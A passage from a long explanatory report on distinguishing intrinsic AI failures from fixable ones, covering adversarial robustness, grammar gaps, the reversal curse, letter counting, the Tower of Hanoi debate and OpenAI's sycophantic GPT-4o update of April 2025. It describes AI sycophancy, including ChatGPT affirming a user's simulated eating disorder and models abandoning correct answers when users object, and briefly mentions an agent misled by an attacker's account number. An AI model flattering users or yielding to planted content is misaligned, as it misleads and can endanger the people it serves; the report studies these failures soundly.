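Because abstaining is pointless under that rule, this version of the mitigation had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. The result shows that GPT-5 could still answer when asked for a guess, so the drop to 0.42 came partly from scoring withheld answers as lost ability. It doesn't show that the consistency check leaves the capability intact. With a stated penalty of one point per error, the original check applied, and GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

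A product could withhold doubtful answers by default and offer them as guesses on request. Users who never ask would still miss some right answers, so this would avoid only part of the loss.

### The dispute over image classifiers

Researchers had a similar dispute about image classifiers between 2018 and 2020. An adversarial example is an image with changes that a person would hardly notice but that make a classifier mislabel it. The main defence is to train on such images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Aleksander Madry and colleagues used this defence on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Accuracy rose from 3.5% to 45.8% on attacked images but fell from 95.2% to 87.3% on ordinary ones.

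In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, also from 2018, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved that such a cost can be unavoidable. Imagine a classifier with one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time and which an attacker can't reverse. It also has many faint clues, which together are right more than 99% of the time but which an attacker can reverse with tiny changes. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate, attacked or not. For any classifier with an error rate of δ on ordinary images, they proved that

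accuracy under attack ≤ δ × 0.95 / 0.05 = 19δ

At 99% ordinary accuracy, δ is 1%, so accuracy under attack can't exceed 19%. To get from 95% to 99%, the classifier has to rely on the faint clues when they contradict the strong one, and an attacker can create that contradiction.

The proof is about an invented dataset, and real photographs may not be like it. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues measured how far apart real images are. On a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, any two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differed by at least 0.21 in at least one pixel value, while the standard attack can change each value by at most 0.031. An attacker couldn't turn one of these images into another with a different label, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on them. Yang and colleagues attributed the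 tradeoff between accuracy and robustness to training methods.

Later results mostly support them. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Brian Bartoldson and colleagues used far more data and compute to reach about 94% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 74% on attacked ones. That recovers most of the ordinary accuracy that Madry and colleagues had lost, but the best classifiers trained without the defence exceed 99%. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that people reach only about 90% on attacked images, because some no longer clearly show the original object. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues noted in 2025 that attacks on image classifiers remain an unsolved problem.

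### Telling a real trade-off from an inefficient method

A trade-off is real within a scope if the capability and the safeguard require different responses to cases that the system can't tell apart. In the electricity bill example, a genuine account number and an attacker's would look the same to the agent. In the dataset invented by Tsipras and colleagues, an attacked image can likewise look exactly like an ordinary one from the other class. If something in scope distinguishes the cases, a mitigation that treats them alike is inefficient.

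The investigator should therefore start with the tasks that the mitigation lost and ask what would have distinguished each one from the failure. Ma and colleagues' sorting of their 96 tasks is a good example. Thirteen were lost because of wording or an overly tight rule, and need better engineering. The other 83 need new information, such as a trusted register of billers' account numbers, which means widening S.

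It also helps to plot failure rate against capability for several kinds of mitigation, each at several settings, because a single point may reflect a badly chosen threshold. If one method has both a lower failure rate and higher capability than another, at least part of the other's capability loss was avoidable. If very different methods all reach the same limit, and the lost tasks are ones that nothing in scope could distinguish from the failure, the company has good reason to treat the loss as unavoidable. It can then have a person approve those tasks, or stop giving them to the agent.

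## Undertrained and mismeasured failures mistaken for intrinsic ones

A failure can survive every change of prompt, appear in several companies' models and persist as those models get larger, and still have a simple remedy. For example, "It's herself that Karen criticised" is acceptable English, but "It's herself that criticised Karen" is not. Meta's Llama 3 70B, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, gave the acceptable sentence the higher probability in only 49.6% of such pairs, which is about chance. The 8-billion-parameter version managed 55%, and SmolLM2 1.7B, from another developer, 53.6%. Yet Renduchintala and Bhatia found in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) that a model with only 124 million parameters reached 72.3% once its training text included about 30 extra sentences of this kind.

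An undertrained failure disappears, or at least shrinks, with more training, more relevant data or a larger model of the same kind. Such failures are easy to mistake for intrinsic ones. They recur across different companies' models because companies train on much the same web text, so a construction that is rare there is rare for all of them. Rewording the prompt doesn't help much either, because it can't bring out a skill the model never learned.

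A developer can tell an undertrained failure from an intrinsic one by changing the length of training, the amount of relevant data and the size of the model, one at a time. If any one of these changes makes the failure rare enough, the failure came from undertraining. It helps to know which change worked, because adding thirty sentences of training data costs almost nothing, while a larger model can be very expensive.

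### Nine grammatical errors

Renduchintala and Bhatia trained GPT-2 Small, an early and simple language model, from scratch on 100 million tokens of web text. They tested it on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired sentences covering 67 grammatical constructions. The model scored below the 50% expected from guessing on nine of them. For each of the nine, they replaced a small part of the web text with documents that another model had written to include the construction, then trained new copies on the altered text. The largest replacement, 1% of the text, added about 3,000 relevant sentences.

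| Construction | None added | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ever" after "only" | 20.9% | 41.9% | 31.0% | 69.4% |
| "There" with "every" or "most" | 23.4% | 13.2% | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| "What" or "that" in a long sentence | 23.8% | 26.4% | 28.6% | 41.2% |
| "Ever" in a question | 30.8% | 38.1% | 35.1% | 44.2% |
| "It's herself that…" | 37.2% | 72.3% | 71.3% | 78.9% |
| Questions about a clause used as a subject | 40.4% | 40.5% | 43.9% | 52.2% |
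| "Ann has read which book?" | 45.3% | 49.3% | 52.5% | 63.2% |
| Questions about two joined clauses | 46.5% | 52.7% | 59.3% | 62.4% |
| "The woman who met the boys hurt herself" | 49.0% | 46.1% | 49.6% | 46.0% |

Eight of the nine improved at the highest dose, and Renduchintala and Bhatia conclude that a shortage of data was the main obstacle for those eight. This slightly overstates the results, since two of the eight were still below 50% and two more were barely above it. A model could reach that level by losing a bias toward the wrong answer, without learning the rule. Even the best result left the model wrong on a fifth of the pairs. Some of the smaller gains may also have had little to do with the relevant sentences. On questions about a clause used as a subject, relevant sentences raised accuracy to 52.2%, but sentences meant to teach "ever" in a question raised it to 49.5%.

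None of the doses improved performance on the last construction. To get it right, the model has to connect "herself" to "the woman" and ignore "the boys", which is closer. Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest that learning this may take many more examples. They didn't try a dose above 1% or a different architecture, so the result doesn't establish that the failure is intrinsic.

They also found that training on a hundred times as much web text improved the same kind of model from 20.9% to 57.8% on "ever" after "only", but left it at about 37% on "It's herself that…". An investigator who had tried only more web text would have called the second failure intrinsic, although 30 sentences were enough to show that it wasn't.

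The added sentences generally left the model's average benchmark score unchanged or slightly higher, but the average can hide losses on individual constructions. After training on sentences like "Ann has read which book?", the model's accuracy on irregular adjectives fell from 91.4% to 74.1%.

### Late learning

Longer training on the same data can also remove a failure, sometimes suddenly, which researchers call grokking. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) credits Power and colleagues with first describing it in 2022, on tasks such as modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A network memorised its training examples perfectly, kept failing at new ones for a long time, and then quickly became almost perfect at those too. Anyone who stopped training early could reasonably have concluded that the network could only memorise.

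However, developers can't count on grokking. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) varied the network size and the modulus, the number at which the arithmetic wraps around. As the modulus grew, fewer network sizes showed the delay consistently. When the modulus was 193, 197 or 199, no size showed the delay in all ten training runs.

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found no single moment at which a language model began to generalise on everything, but it did find smaller delayed jumps. In four groups of mathematical material, for example, benchmark scores rose after the loss on the matching training text had levelled off. A flat training loss is therefore weak evidence that a failure is permanent.

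In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar delay in grammar. They split BLiMP pairs according to whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. On all five constructions they analysed, models reached 80% accuracy sooner on seen phrases than on unseen ones. A test on unseen phrases between those two points would have found a failure that went away with more training.

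But Muckatira and colleagues chose constructions on which accuracy on unseen phrases eventually reached 80%, so their study can't show how often longer training works. Sometimes it lowers accuracy instead, as in Renduchintala and Bhatia's longer training run, where accuracy on "It's herself that…" rose early and then gradually declined.

### How the verdict on the reversal curse changed

The reversal curse first looked like a basic limit of language models. Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. None of their fixes worked, but they said a different training setup might avoid the problem. Two months later, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which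 Llama scored 0%.

More ordinary text doesn't solve the problem. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* points out that most facts are rare even in trillions of tokens, so a model may see many of them in only one order. Relevant data works much better, but the 50% accuracy that Ma and colleagues achieved in 2026 depended on how they worded the added sentences. Adding "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't help their pretrained model at all, but adding "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" did, especially when they repeated each original fact six times.

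Even then, accuracy ranged from 12% to 55% depending on how strongly training penalized large parameters. Accuracy was close to 100% when the names were numbers one token long, but only 10% when they were three tokens long. A team that happened to start with long names or the wrong penalty could have reported another failed fix.

The later fixes don't work equally well on every test. After the masked-word training that Coda-Forno and colleagues used, an ordinary language model correctly answered 45% of reversed questions about fictional celebrities, but only 16.7% of those comparing nonsense words. So the claim that nothing helps was wrong, but researchers haven't solved the problem.

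### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

In late 2024, most language models answered that "strawberry" contains two Rs, when it contains three. As with DEEPSEEK, the error came from how the word is split into tokens. GPT-4o receives it as "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024).

*A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) concluded that models "cannot reason over the word" because they receive only a number for each token. But it also gave a workaround, in which ChatGPT correctly counted the Rs in "strawberry" when asked to list the letters in order first and then count the Rs in the list. The model must therefore have learned how to spell the word, but it couldn't reliably spell and count in one step.

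OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, counted the letters correctly without being told to list them, although it took about 22 seconds. Models receive tokens rather than letters, which is still a good explanation of why they miscounted. But it was a mistake to conclude that they can't count letters, because a model can produce the letters itself.

An investigator can check an explanation like this by removing the suspected cause. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) describes a test that inserts separators between letters so that each letter becomes its own token. If most of the errors then disappear, tokenization was probably the cause, and adding separators is also an easy fix.

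### The Illusion of Thinking

Sometimes the test is at fault instead of the model. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a study of reasoning models from a group at Apple, set off a long argument about this. The study gave the models four kinds of puzzle and made each one steadily harder. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

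On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzle was large enough. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm and asking them only to follow it didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, went further and called the chances that models like Claude or o3 would reach human-level general intelligence "truly remote".

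The most widely shared reply was Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written largely by Claude Opus. One of its objections was that the models had run out of tokens. They had to list every move, at about ten tokens each, in an answer of at most 64,000 tokens. The last column below shows the chance of a perfect list if each move has an independent 99% chance of being right.

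| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Almost zero |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost zero |

The objection holds for 15 disks, since no model could fit the full list into its answer, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed all sizes above 12. But it can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the list takes up only about 4% of the available space. Shojaee and colleagues also pointed out that the first wrong move in an eight-disk puzzle typically came at around move 40, long before space could run out.

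The accumulation of small errors may also explain the results in the last column, though probably not entirely. A model that gets 99% of moves right would usually solve five disks and usually fail at eight, even with the same accuracy per move. But a first error at around move 40 suggests an error rate of about 2.5% per move. At that rate, a model would solve five disks only 46% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved them. Its errors must have become more frequent on the larger puzzle.

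Another objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The original study included these unsolvable puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them. Shojaee and colleagues also removed these cases, but replied that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes just 11 moves to solve.

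Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. Gemini had little trouble with three pairs, so that failure was specific to the models Apple had tested. It also solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which is easier than its size suggests. Two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and this can repeat until everyone is over, without separating anyone from their own agent. The hardest version was five pairs with a boat for three.

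Lawsen later said his paper was a joke full of errors, according to The Decoder. Marcus used this to dismiss the paper in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, but its point about unsolvable puzzles was correct. Before concluding that a model can't do a task, an investigator should check that the task is possible and that a correct answer would fit within the model's output limit.

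### Getting the best out of a model

Elicitation means the prompts, tools and working budget a tester uses to bring out what a model can do. Weak elicitation can produce a result that looks like a limit of the model. In the Tower of Hanoi, the number of disks a system could manage depended heavily on the setup.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the puzzle a few moves at a time, so that it never had to write a long answer. It still failed at about eight disks, which is evidence that output limits weren't the main problem. When they had two copies of the model take turns solving the puzzle together, the pair began to struggle at four disks and often moved the same disks back and forth endlessly. A tester who had tried only the two-copy method would have underestimated the model's limit by about half.

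Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got much further by changing the surrounding system. They used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and requested each move separately. For every move, the system collected answers until one led every other by a fixed number of votes. It also threw out answers with signs of confusion, such as the wrong format.

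Suppose a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance of choosing the right move is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

At p = 99%, with a lead of three votes, the chance of a mistake on each move is about one in 970,000, and the chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake is 34%. A lead of four votes raises the chance of finishing without a mistake to 99%. The system finished the puzzle without an error, and relatively small models without a reasoning mode were good enough.

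Voting, like averaging, removes only random errors, so it worked here because the model's most common answer was the right move. Meyerson and colleagues also chose the steps themselves, so their result shows that the model could carry out a long procedure but doesn't show that it could devise one. Still, anyone who could change the software around the model could have fixed the failure at eight disks.

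In a simpler test, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. He reported very high accuracy but ran only a few trials. Lawrence Chan of the evaluation group METR asked why anyone should judge a model without the tools that ordinary chatbots have. Shojaee and colleagues answered that they wanted to measure reasoning. They argued that a teacher who sets an integral already knows the answer and learns nothing about a student who gets it from software.

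Both sides have a point, because they are considering different scopes of change. A company that needs the puzzle solved should allow the program, which leaves hardly any failure to explain. A researcher who wants to know how well a model can follow a long procedure unaided has good reason to forbid it, but it would be a mistake to treat the result as a limit on what the company can build.

### Verdicts with an expiry date

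In February 2026, Live Science's *Not how you build a digital mind* reported on a survey of reasoning failures in transformers. The survey argued that these models are inherently prone to such failures because, on long problems, they can lose track of key information and fall back on patterns from their training data. Peiyang Song, a co-author, said that scaling alone was unlikely to resolve all of them. Live Science also quoted Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute, who said "we've basically found the limits of transformers".

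Eight months later, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about which approximations computers can find efficiently. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. In December, an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026) on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Both proofs have versions that a computer can check.

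These results are very hard to reconcile with the idea that language models had reached their limits in February. They don't refute Song's narrower claim, because a model can prove a famous theorem and still fail at something easy, and because the companies changed far more than scale. Mathematics also suits a system that makes mistakes, since a proof checker can reject any number of bad attempts before accepting a good one. Most legal advice, apart from its citations, can't be checked this way.

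Any claim that a model "cannot" do something should therefore include the model's name, the date and when to test it again. For example, an evaluator could write, "In June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without tools and with a limit of 64,000 tokens, could not reliably list the moves for eight disks. This result needs retesting when the model, the limit or the tools change." A reader can check this a year later, unlike "Language models can't reason," which is too vague to test and may have been false when written.

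The same goes for claims that a failure is gone. Training can suppress a failure that later returns, and inverse scaling trends have reversed more than once.

### When a good score is mistaken for a cure

The opposite mistake is to assume that a perfect score on a familiar test means the failure is gone. By March 2026, *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) was describing the "strawberry" problem as one models had struggled with "until recently". But *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) found that in November 2025, leading models answered the usual question correctly and still failed on small variations of it. Gemini gave a wrong answer when the prompt misspelled the word with an extra R and included a distracting remark in brackets. The paper also gives evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself.

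*Spelling Bee Embeddings* gives only a handful of screenshots, chosen because the models got them wrong, so they can't show how often models still miscount. But they do show that getting "strawberry" right is no longer much evidence that a model can count letters in general.

Larger benchmarks can have the same problem. Shojaee and colleagues compared models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Human contestants did better in 2025, which suggests that the questions were, if anything, easier. But the models did worse, possibly because some of the 2024 questions were in their training data.

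Even an accurate benchmark score can be too low for the job. Meyerson and colleagues point out that a system that gets 1% of steps wrong will typically fail after about 100 steps. A model can therefore score 99% on a benchmark, which many people would consider solving it, and still be useless for a task that takes a thousand steps with no chance to correct a mistake.

Many fresh questions test a fix better than one famous question does. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) used 7,790 words and found that GPT-4o often failed. A tester today could go further by inventing the words. By the rule of three, no errors on 1,000 invented words would suggest a failure rate below about 0.3%.

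## All the markers applied to one incident: the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT to an updated version of GPT-4o, finishing the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them when it shouldn't have. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

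OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the incident to too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more complicated cause. OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

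The update had done well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives two groups of users different versions and compares their reactions. The users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company launched it, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test compared the right two models, but it measured how much users liked them, which is a poor way to detect sycophancy because people often like flattery.

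### A regression and a tendency

The incident involved two failures. The April regression was a sudden increase in flattery in one version of GPT-4o. The general tendency was the model's flattery of users before and after that version.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update, and *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the incident, points out that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions for some time. Sycophancy also persisted after the rollback. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a sycophancy test where lower is better, while the two main GPT-5 models scored 0.052 and 0.040. Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the incident gives a score for the withdrawn version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery the rollback removed.

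The April regression was a fixable defect, because restoring the old version removed it and left users with the capability they had a week earlier. The rollback also removed whatever improvements the update had brought, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI could have kept them without the extra flattery.

### Do people's ratings reward agreement?

The training objective seems the most likely cause of the April regression, because OpenAI had just added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Retraining the model without that reward would have tested this explanation, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so.

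There is more evidence on the general tendency towards sycophancy, but it is mixed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although no single feature shifted the probability by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

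Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) asked in *From Preference Data to Personalization* whether people still prefer agreement when the user is wrong. They used a model to grade the answers in three human preference datasets. The last column of the table covers only cases in which the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. It gives the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

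| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap when the user's moral claim was invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Chatbot Arena's raters were ordinary users comparing models, much like the ChatGPT users who pressed the thumbs buttons. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study their differing values. So the preference for flattery depends on whom a developer asks and how, and the developer can change both.

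*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among a model's highest-scoring answers. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim in 20% of its answers, but in 30% of its highest-scoring ones. Training towards high scores will make it agree more often, even though most of the highest-scoring answers correct the user.

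An investigator also can't rule out the training data by searching it for flattery. The only reliable check is to train a model on the data and measure its behavior. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a model learned sycophancy from pairs of preferred and rejected answers that contained no blatant examples of it. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was the preferred one 10.6% of the time.

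Preference training also can't be the whole cause. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training and found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model (pretrained only) already leaned towards an answer suggested in the prompt, generally more so when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Giving up a correct answer when the user objects came mostly from post-training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models they could test mostly kept their correct answers, while nearly all the post-trained models gave up more of theirs, regardless of how confident they had been.

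An investigator should therefore say which behaviour an incident involved. Changing the ratings might stop a model from giving in when users object but have less effect on its tendency to accept whatever the prompt suggests. Some of that tendency is useful, because a model that gave no weight to what users told it couldn't be corrected by them.

### Do larger models flatter more?

In its accounts of the April regression, OpenAI describes new post-training and doesn't suggest that a larger model was the cause, so the marker about capability hardly applies.

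Early studies disagreed about how sycophantic base models are. As Yao and colleagues recount, Jerry Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that sycophancy in Google's PaLM base models grew with scale. Also in 2023, a researcher writing as nostalgebraist found little or none in OpenAI's base models. Yao and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters themselves and found that a user's suggestion influenced the model at every size.

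Counting changed answers can mislead here, because a suggestion changes a model's answer only if its push towards the new answer is larger than the old answer's lead. In log-odds, a push of 2 overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 5. Post-training increased the typical lead by a factor of about 2 to 20, so a post-trained model can change fewer answers while giving the user's suggestion just as much weight. The larger leads also make its wrong answers harder to correct.

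Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on everyday choices, such as what to name a cat. With the main wording, newer models in most families were less likely to agree when the user added "right?" to the end of a question. But newer models are usually more capable and have also been trained differently, so the trend doesn't show whether capability or training explains the drop. The evidence doesn't support the claim that sycophancy inevitably grows with capability, or establish that a larger model would fix it.

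### Other companies' assistants

The most useful comparison for the April regression is the version of GPT-4o just before it. That version was less sycophantic, so the extra flattery wasn't necessary for the capabilities GPT-4o already had.

The general tendency toward sycophancy recurs in almost all models. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from several companies on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In posts where the community had decided that they were, the models endorsed the person's actions 51% of the time on average.

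But the rate of sycophancy varies widely between models. On a benchmark of 3,298 messages written to invite unwarranted agreement, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found rates from 0.18% to 47.88% across 14 models, with some Claude models close to zero. The lowest rate is about six failures in the whole test. A widely used assistant can therefore avoid sycophancy almost entirely, at least on this benchmark.

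That result has a limit too. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, unwarranted agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 in GPT-4o Mini. ChatGPT's memory feature also gives the model information about the user, so a test that leaves out such information would probably understate the problem.

### Training against it, and what that costs

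OpenAI's new system prompt reduced much of the harm from the April update within hours, and the rollback removed the rest of the increase in sycophancy. To reduce sycophancy more generally, the company trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score as part of the reward. The score was 64% lower than the latest GPT-4o's in one of GPT-5's main models and 72% lower in the other. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers from GPT-5's faster model were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

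That is a large improvement, but GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides this training. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers closed only 26% of the gap on sycophancy in a small open model, so targeted training doesn't always work as well.

A fix can also be limited to one wording. In Parikh's study, one GPT-5.6 model agreed 28 percentage points less often when the user added "right?", but 48 points more often when the user first said "I've settled on" that option. Stating a preference in this way raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models. The choices had no wrong answer, so agreeing did little harm. But a developer who tested only questions ending in "right?" could easily conclude that sycophancy was gone.

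How much helpfulness a model appears to lose when sycophancy is removed depends on how the developer measures helpfulness. In experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues found that participants trusted sycophantic answers more and rated them higher in quality. If a company measures capability with ratings like these, reducing flattery will look like a loss even when the advice improves. The sycophancy section of the GPT-5 system card gives no figure for helpfulness alongside the drop in flattery.

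Making a model warmer may also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) describes five models trained on answers rewritten in a warmer style, with the content kept the same as far as possible. Wrong answers rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Training on colder rewrites mostly left accuracy unchanged or improved it. With one exception, the warmer models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

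This is evidence that one way of adding warmth also adds sycophancy, but it doesn't establish that removing sycophancy requires giving up warmth. For one experiment, Cheng and colleagues prepared warm and neutral versions of both sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies, which shows that a reply can be warm without taking the user's side. The missing experiment would apply several kinds of anti-sycophancy training to one model and plot warmth against unwarranted agreement for each.

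### Combining markers as odds

An investigator can combine the evidence with Bayes' rule. The odds that a failure is intrinsic are the probability that it is intrinsic divided by the probability that it is fixable. Each new piece of evidence multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the failure is intrinsic divided by its probability if the failure is fixable:

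new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If the odds that a failure is intrinsic start at 1 to 1, and the evidence is four times as likely with an intrinsic failure as with a fixable defect, the new odds are 4 to 1, or an 80% probability that the failure is intrinsic. Nobody has measured these ratios for the four markers, so **all the ratios below are invented**.

Multiplying several ratios is correct only if the markers are independent once we know which kind of failure it is. For sycophancy they aren't, because companies train on similar human ratings. If those ratings reward flattery, sycophancy will appear in several companies' models for that reason alone. Imagine 100 intrinsic and 100 fixable failures, where a failure of either kind recurs elsewhere 90% of the time if training rewards it and 15% of the time if training doesn't.

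| Marker | Intrinsic failures | Fixable failures | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rewards the failure | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| The failure recurs in other companies' models | 75 | 30 | 2.5 |
| Both | 72 | 18 | 4 |

An investigator who multiplied the first two ratios would get odds of 4 × 2.5 = 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%. The correct ratio for both markers together is 72/18, or 4, which gives 80%. Multiplying overstates the odds by a factor of 2.5 because, in this example, recurrence adds nothing once we know that training rewards the failure. With a third marker that depends on the reward in the same way, multiplying would give odds of 25 to 1, or 96%, while the correct answer would still be 80%. Recurrence across several companies' models also counts for less than the number of models suggests, as the formula for the effective number of models shows.

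For the general tendency, suppose a company can tolerate unwarranted agreement in 1% of the conversations that invite it. The invented ratios depend on whether the company is willing to change the training reward.

| Evidence | Reward stays the same | Reward may change |
|---|---|---|
| Some ratings favour agreement, and other companies' assistants flatter too | 4 | 1.5 |
| No clear trend with model size | 1 | 1 |
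| GPT-5's training cut sycophancy sharply, and some Claude models almost avoid it on one test | 1 | 0.25 |
| All of it, starting from odds of 1 to 1 | 4 | 0.375 |
| Probability that the failure is intrinsic | 80% | 27% |

GPT-5 and the Claude models share one ratio in the table because both results probably come from developers training against sycophancy. Giving each its own ratio would repeat the same mistake in the other direction. The 0.25 is a guess. Doubling it raises the 27% to 43%, and halving it lowers the 27% to 16%, so an investigator should report a range.

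The April regression needs no such calculation, because the rollback worked.

### Which tests to run first

The order of the tests matters because a quick test can make a slow one unnecessary. Suppose that comparing two versions takes 2 hours and has a 40% chance of settling the question, while retraining takes 100 hours and has an 80% chance. Starting with the comparison takes an average of 2 + 0.6 × 100 = 62 hours, while starting with retraining takes an average of 100 + 0.2 × 2 = 100.4 hours.

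For most failures, a sensible order would be:

1. Check that the failure is real. Read some of the failed answers, have an expert check the marking, and look for ordinary bugs and recent changes to the system prompt.
2. Run the same messages on the previous version. If it doesn't fail, roll back the update and look for the cause afterwards.
3. Change the wording, the system prompt and any stored information about the user, and repeat each case several times.
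4. Try the same cases on other companies' models that are equally helpful.
5. Examine the rewards and training data, then retrain small copies with one suspect signal removed at a time.
6. Train the full model against the failure. Test it on fresh cases in new wordings, and measure helpfulness with something other than users' approval.
7. Compare several model sizes with the same training, but only if a larger model is one of the remedies under consideration.

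The investigator can stop once a test shows that the failure is fixable. OpenAI could have done the second step before launch if it had had a sycophancy test, since it had both versions of GPT-4o and was already comparing them.

### A sample finding

The finding below uses the published evidence on GPT-4o, along with the invented tolerable rate and likelihood ratios.

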